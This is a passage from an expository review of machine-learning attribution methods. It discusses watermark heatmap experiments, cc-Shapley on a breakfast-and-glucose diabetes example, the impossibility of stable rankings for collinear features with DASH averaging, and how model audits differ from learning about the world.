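Training did affect the scores in another way, because watermarks scored highest in networks trained without them. When these networks were compared with either of the other groups, the training condition explained 3 to 33 percent of the variation. A user who relied on the scores to detect learned shortcuts would therefore find the strongest signal in networks that had not learned one.

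Clark and colleagues also reversed the pixel coding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value instead of the darkest. The pictures stayed the same, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now scored the area lower with the watermark than without it, as did IG for the networks trained on watermarks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still scored it higher with the watermark.

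For IG, the usual reference value of zero probably explains the reversal, since bright pixels are far from zero in the usual coding and close to it in the reversed coding. Some of the effect that the study attributes to visibility may therefore come from distance to the reference value. The study used default settings throughout, so it can't show how much a better reference value would help.

A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images. Every method except deconvolution assigned lightness a larger share of the attribution in brighter images, regardless of what the network had learned about lightness.

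Clark and colleagues' conclusion that the scores are largely independent of the model goes further than their results. The networks trained without watermarks lost some accuracy when watermarks appeared, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a high score for it may have been accurate. The better evidence is that the scores were nearly the same for networks that exploited the watermark and networks that did not. The study used only one type of network, so others may behave differently.

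### Breakfast and diabetes

Telling a suppressor from an informative feature requires knowledge of what causes what, according to Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15 percent of patients have diabetes.

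With these numbers, a patient with a reading of 125 after an average breakfast of 60 has a 3 percent chance of diabetes. A second patient with the same reading after a light breakfast of 20 has a 96 percent chance, because the food explains so little of the reading. Breakfast matters a great deal for interpreting the test, even though it has no bearing on who has diabetes. The second patient's Shapley values are as follows.

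| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose of 125 | +0.364 | +0.364 |
| Carbohydrate of 20 | +0.441 | 0 |
| Sum | +0.805 | +0.364 |

The ordinary values attribute more of the increase to the light breakfast than to the glucose reading. Large breakfasts tend to get negative scores, as if they protected people from diabetes. This happens because breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose. For a given reading, diabetes is more likely after a smaller breakfast, because the breakfast explains less of the glucose. The two causes therefore appear related even though they are not. Statisticians call a common effect like glucose a collider.

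cc-Shapley changes how the other features enter the calculation. For every set $S$ of other features, it computes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \text{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(S)]$$

and averages the results with the usual Shapley weights. Here $\text{do}(S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ to their values from outside, which cuts them off from their normal causes. If a doctor set a patient's glucose to 125 with an infusion, the reading would reveal nothing about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast scores 0. Setting the breakfast leaves the glucose reading informative, so glucose keeps its score. The price is completeness. The probability rose by 0.805, but the cc-Shapley values add up to only 0.364.

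Scoring each feature by its own association with the target would be a simpler remedy that gives breakfast 0 without requiring any causal knowledge, but it fails when two features matter only together. The two fair coins from the first section, where the outcome is 1 if they differ, would each score 0. cc-Shapley gives each coin 0.25 when they differ. CI also handles this case, because it holds the other coin at its known value. Martin and Haufe show the same failure with a target that is the product of two features, though their example works only if the features take the values −1 and 1, not 0 and 1 as printed.

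The coins also show that the statistical association property is too strict as a general rule, because it would require a score of 0 for both coins. cc-Shapley satisfies the property when every causal connection produces a statistical association, which is not the case for the coins.

In simulated data where a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values were lower for heavier people, and cc-Shapley corrected the direction. Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on real measurements of protein levels in cells, where it restored a slight positive relation between one protein and the target that ordinary Shapley values had blurred or reversed. Nobody knows the correct scores for those data, so the main evidence for the corrected scores is that they look more like each protein's own association with the target. The coin example shows that this association is an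 imperfect guide.

The method needs a diagram of which features cause which, with no hidden common causes, and drawing one usually takes expert knowledge. It also requires fitting two models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features. It does not apply directly to images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one image to the next. In the form tested, it explains the target rather than a particular classifier, so it cannot show that a hospital's model relies on breakfast.

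### Rankings of nearly identical features

Features that carry almost the same information cause another problem, even when both are informative. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such collinear features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
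- Complete: it decides the order of every pair. This has nothing to do with the completeness of scores.

Suppose $x_2$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$. One training run produces the model $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another produces $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, and both predict equally well. A faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other. A stable ranking uses the same order for both, so it is wrong about one of them unless it leaves the pair undecided. The proof covers any score, including CI, and assumes only that two models with opposite rankings exist. Caraker and colleagues verified it with the proof checker Lean. When two features are interchangeable in the data, such models are easy to construct, because swapping the features in one model gives an equally accurate model with the scores swapped.

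Most of their experiments used boosted trees. In 50 models trained on breast-cancer data, the ranking of two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the worst perimeter and the worst area, flipped at a rate of 48 percent, where 50 percent would be random. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped at a rate of only 2 percent because one feature was clearly more useful to the models. In a survey of 77 datasets with 20 models each, 52 datasets had at least one correlated pair whose less common order appeared in more than 10 percent of the models. There is less evidence for neural networks. Across five versions of the language model DistilBERT trained to judge film reviews, the attention-based order of neighbouring words was unstable by the same 10 percent standard in 14.5 percent of pairs.

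Their remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's global score. Averaging over $M$ models divides the variance of the score by $M$, so a real difference between two features gradually emerges from the noise. To get the order wrong at most 5 percent of the time, the user needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference from model to model. For perimeter and area this gives about 120 models. The paper reports that the flip rate fell from 30 percent with 25 models to 0 with 50, but it had only 50 models to average. The last figure probably means just that there is one way to choose 50 models out of 50.

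Averaging scores across models does not rank features that are truly interchangeable. In theory they tie, but averages over a finite number of models are almost never exactly equal, so the user needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest declaring one when the gap is smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The averaged scores also no longer describe any single model. If the model in use has a weight of 0.9 on $x_1$ and 0.1 on $x_2$, a tie describes it poorly.

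### Auditing a model and learning about the world

An engineer responsible for the seizure detector has good reason to want a high score for the noise sensor. If that sensor fails and its reading sticks at 0, the model's output for the patient in the first table is 3 instead of 1. A score of 0 would hide this dependence, and a developer who removed features scored as unimportant would break the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers need to know every feature a model uses. Different users can reasonably require different scores. Under the minimum requirement of Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, importance should be zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to the others, so a suppressor must get a non-zero score. The statistical association property requires a score of zero for the same feature.

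Averaging over models raises the same issue. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model relies on income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. The main reason given to a rejected applicant could change if the lender retrained the model, so they recommend averaging the scores over 25 models and naming both factors. This is sensible for describing what the data support, but one particular model rejected the applicant, and its scores do not depend on what another training run might have produced. For debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend that model's own scores, with a warning that they are unstable.

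Regulators may need both kinds of information. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score. An attribution score cannot distinguish these cases. Making the second kind of model ignore sex could make it less accurate and less fair. In a milder example, the networks trained with watermarks on half of each class scored 0.89 on all three test sets, so a heatmap that highlights the watermark is no reason to retrain them.

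Someone studying a disease needs to avoid the opposite error. The score for breakfast is useful for reading a glucose test, but taking it as advice to eat more carbohydrate would be dangerous. Likewise, treating a symptom can lower a model's estimate of the disease without affecting the disease. Checking each feature's own association with the target helps identify suspect features. A high score with no such association suggests that the feature is a suppressor or, like the coins, is informative only in combination with another.
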